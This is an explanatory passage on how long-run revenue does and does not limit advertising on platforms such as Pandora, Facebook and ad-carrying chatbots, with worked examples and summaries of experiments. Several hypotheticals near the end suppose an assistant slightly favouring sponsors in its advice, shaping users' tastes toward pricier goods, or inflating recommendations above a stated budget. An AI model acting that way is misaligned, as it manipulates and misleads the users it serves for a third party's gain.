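If the linear trend continued, the total number of ads heard would peak at a load of about 26 ads an hour. That is far outside the range Pandora tested, and listeners would probably cut back sharply at a much lower load. Within the tested range, though, the lost listening fell far short of offsetting the extra ads.

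Falling ad prices could impose a lower limit. Suppose each ad sells for 10 cents minus 1 cent for every ad played per hour. If listeners didn't react to ads at all, the platform would earn most with 5 ads an hour. With Pandora's line for listeners' reactions, it would earn most with 4.7. In this example, the limit comes almost entirely from advertisers paying less per ad when there are more ads in an hour.

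Each additional ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a $4.99 monthly ad-free subscription by 0.14 percentage points and the share who stopped listening by 0.34 points. A platform that sells an ad-free version, as OpenAI does, therefore recovers part of the revenue it loses when ads drive users away. Goli and colleagues could not say whether the benefits of more ads outweighed the costs, because their agreement with Pandora ruled out a full comparison.

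### Facebook with and without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a comparison group by randomly assigning a small share of new accounts to see almost no ads. This group made up 0.5% of users in 2022. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from this group. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and each person knew that the researchers might follow through.

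The median user without ads valued Facebook at $31.95, and the median user with ads valued it at $31.04. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25, so the researchers conclude that ads reduce the median value of Facebook by no more than about a tenth. But users with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site. The researchers suggest that ads may draw people to other sites, and regard time spent as a poor measure of benefit.

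The survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous month, so it may understate the harm from ads. Suppose that, without ads, users' valuations of Facebook would be spread evenly from $0 to $64 a month, with a median of $32. If ads lowered every valuation by $3, users who had valued it at less than $3 would leave. The median among the rest would be $30.50, so the measured loss would be $1.50, half the true figure.

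Both groups also used a service that Facebook had designed to earn money from ads. The comparison therefore measures the effect of seeing ads, but not how different Facebook would be if ads had never funded it. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the study.

Independent researchers have since found a similarly weak reaction. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For one group, the extension hid ads, reducing the number they saw by 82%. Their active time on Facebook rose by only 6% over six weeks, and the effect was no larger after nineteen. The payment they wanted for giving up Facebook did not change. The researchers recruited through Facebook ads to exclude people with ad blockers, but this probably also left out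 many people who dislike ads too much to click on them.

Another group saw the usual number of ads, but the extension replaced them with ads that Facebook had chosen for other people. Over the longer period, this group's time on Facebook fell by 13%. Badly matched ads apparently put people off more than the number of ads did, which fits Google's finding that users respond to quality. Long-run revenue may therefore give a platform a good reason to make ads relevant but not much reason to show fewer.

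*Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) also found that Facebook and Instagram users react little to ad load. Meta commissioned that research for its defence in an antitrust case, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Time-Based Competition Defines Digital Markets*.

### Why the results disagree about harm

Pandora's listeners clearly disliked the extra ads, but Facebook's users hardly seemed to mind seeing ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a search engine experiment by Sahni and Zhang (2024), in which users were less satisfied when the researchers cut their ad load by 17% than users who saw more ads.

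Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Time spent, willingness to click and the payment people would accept to give up a service can move in different directions. The medium probably matters too. A Pandora listener has to sit through an ad, a Facebook user can scroll past it, and someone searching for running shoes may be glad to find a shop. The ads beneath ChatGPT's answers are closest to those of Facebook and Google. Ads inside the answer are harder to skip, but readers often don't notice them and so don't leave because of them.

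### Long-run value in training

Engineers tried to build users' reactions into the training of advertising systems before chatbots carried ads. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, describe revenue and engagement as objectives that often conflict, and ran experiments on how members' behaviour changes over time with different ads. A feed suits this kind of training because the system finds out within seconds whether a user keeps scrolling. Reinforcement learning, the general method behind training on a reward, can then take later income into account:

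value of an action = income now + γ × expected value of what follows

In 2019, Xiangyu Zhao and others used a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, in a system called DEAR. For each new batch of content, DEAR decided whether to insert an ad, which ad and where. Its reward combined the income from the ad with a bonus if the user kept browsing and a deduction if the user left.

Suppose an ad earns 5 cents, and a user who keeps scrolling is worth another 30 cents on average. Users keep scrolling 70% of the time after an ad and 90% of the time without one. With γ at 1, showing the ad is worth 5 + 21 = 26 cents and leaving it out is worth 27, so the system doesn't show it. With γ at 0.5, the values are 15.5 and 13.5 cents, so the system shows it. γ plays the same role as the discount rate in the two-year example, and someone at the company has to set it.

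The newer systems for chatbots use rewards that cover a shorter period. LLM-Auction's reward extends only to the clicks on a single reply. Microsoft's gate for Copilot receives a separate reward for each decision to show ads. Neither reward includes whether the user comes back.

### Crediting a departure to one answer

Adding a term for return visits is difficult because users leave long after they read the answers that made them leave. A user might read 200 answers in three months, see ads under 40 of them, and then switch to another assistant. The log records the departure but not which answer, if any, caused it.

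A randomised test of one answer would hardly help. If 80% of users are still active after three months and a single bad ad lowers that share by 0.01 percentage points, an operator would need about 250 million people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A click on the same ad is logged within a minute. Training that uses both signals will therefore learn much more slowly from departures than from clicks, if it learns from departures at all.

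Estimates from logs alone can also be wrong. Goli and colleagues repeated their analysis using only Pandora's control group, as if there had been no experiment. Depending on the statistical method, they estimated that one more ad an hour reduced listening by between 3.5% and 11.5%, when the real figure was 2.1%. They suspect this was partly because of limits on repeating the same ad, which mean that people who listen all day run out of available ads and hear fewer per hour. In the logs, extra ads even appeared to reduce subscriptions, although the experiment showed that they increased them.

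Google's engineers avoided the problem by measuring whole policies. They used the results of their long-run studies to fit a model that predicts users' long-run reactions from the quality of the ads, and they included these predictions in the ad system's objective. An operator could do the same for an assistant by adding the predicted long-run effect to the reward for each answer.

That prediction would be another proxy for training to exploit, and a weak one. Each data point for Google's model came from a study of about three months, so the engineers had "extremely small data at Google". They also found it much harder to predict the effects of changes to the page design than the effects of changes to the ads. Sponsored text inside an answer would be a bigger change than any of those, so the predictor would be least reliable where a language model has the most freedom.

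### When the argument fails

The argument that long-run revenue limits the number of ads is weakest when users have no better alternative. Television viewers can leave easily, and Goli and colleagues cite a study by Wilbur (2008) in which a 10% cut in advertising time could raise the audience by 25%. The audience as a whole would then see more ads, so the cut would raise revenue. Wilbur did not run an experiment, and his figure may be too high for the same reasons as the estimates from Pandora's logs. On Facebook, by contrast, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found little sign that changing the ads moved people to rival platforms.

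More rivals would not necessarily mean fewer ads. Katz and Allcott (2025), in *Digital Media Mergers*, simulated separating Instagram from Facebook and found that ad loads would rise, benefiting advertisers and harming users and platforms. ChatGPT users can switch to other assistants, including some without ads, but someone who has spent months giving an assistant instructions and personal details has more to lose by switching than a television viewer does by changing channels.

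Harm that users never trace to advertising doesn't cause them to leave. In the two-year example, the share who leave is then zero, so the heavy ad load earns more at any discount rate. Long-run revenue can deter a platform from showing clutter, because users see the clutter, but it does little to deter the platform from slightly favouring a sponsor in its advice.

Pressure to earn income quickly has the same effect as a high discount rate, because a company that must impress investors this year has little reason to protect a user's value three years from now. The slow response that Goli and colleagues measured makes this worse, since a manager judged on one year's results would see the whole gain from extra ads but only part of the loss. OpenAI may face this pressure because it spends heavily, though its stated policy is to put trust before revenue.

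A platform can also limit ads only for the users who would leave. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that, other things equal, a platform earns most by showing more ads to the people who react least to them. Suppose two people would each spend 100 minutes a day on a platform without ads, and each additional ad per hour cuts the first person's daily time by 10 minutes and the second's by 5. The platform earns most by showing the first person 5 ads an hour and the second 10.

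Facebook's ad loads are consistent with this. Lasting differences between people accounted for about two thirds of the variation across days and users, and age was the best predictor of those differences. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* analyses a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. Moving ads from some listeners to others could raise subscription profit by 7% without lowering ad profit, but listeners would be 2% worse off on average.

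Finally, persuasion can make users more valuable. Suppose an assistant's answers drive away 10% of its 1,000 users but give the rest a taste for expensive hiking boots, which raises each user's yearly value to advertisers from $1.50 to $1.80. The platform then earns $1,620 a year instead of $1,500. A platform that plans ten years ahead gains more from this than one that plans one year ahead, so it has a stronger incentive to change what people want.

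### How much shared interest is enough

A platform that wants its users to return shares some of their interests. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much two parties' interests must overlap for communication between them to work. In its model, a user reports data to a system that learns from it, and the two prefer different results. The user can skew the report, and the system can allow for that. The paper is about supervised learning, but the same logic applies to a user who tells an assistant his budget.

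Suppose that, for each user, the assistant would most like to recommend boots at some price between $0 and $200, with every price equally likely, and that the user would prefer a pair $20 cheaper. Users who expect a markup understate their budgets, and an assistant that expects this marks them up again. In the most informative stable outcome, the user can only get across which of two groups he belongs to, and the assistant recommends boots at $70 or $170. If *b* is the gap between the two preferences as a share of the whole range, the number of groups is the largest *n* for which

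2 · *b* · *n* · (*n* − 1) < 1

| Gap between user and assistant | Groups the user can convey |
|---|---|
| $2 | 7 |
| $10 | 3 |
| $20 | 2 |
| $50 or more | 1 |

If the gap is a quarter of the range or more, nothing the user says about his budget can help, and everyone gets a recommendation of $100. Aryal and colleagues show that the user can still convey his other needs exactly if they are unrelated to the price, so the assistant would still learn his shoe size and that he has weak ankles.

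Aryal and colleagues take the gap as given. They note that a system's owner has to satisfy users well enough to keep them, but they don't calculate how far this narrows the gap. The experiments at Pandora and Facebook suggest that the need to keep users narrows the gap only a little for the number of ads. The model also assumes that both sides know how large the gap is. A user who doesn't know that the assistant earns more from expensive boots would state his real budget, and the assistant could add $20 or $60 to it.
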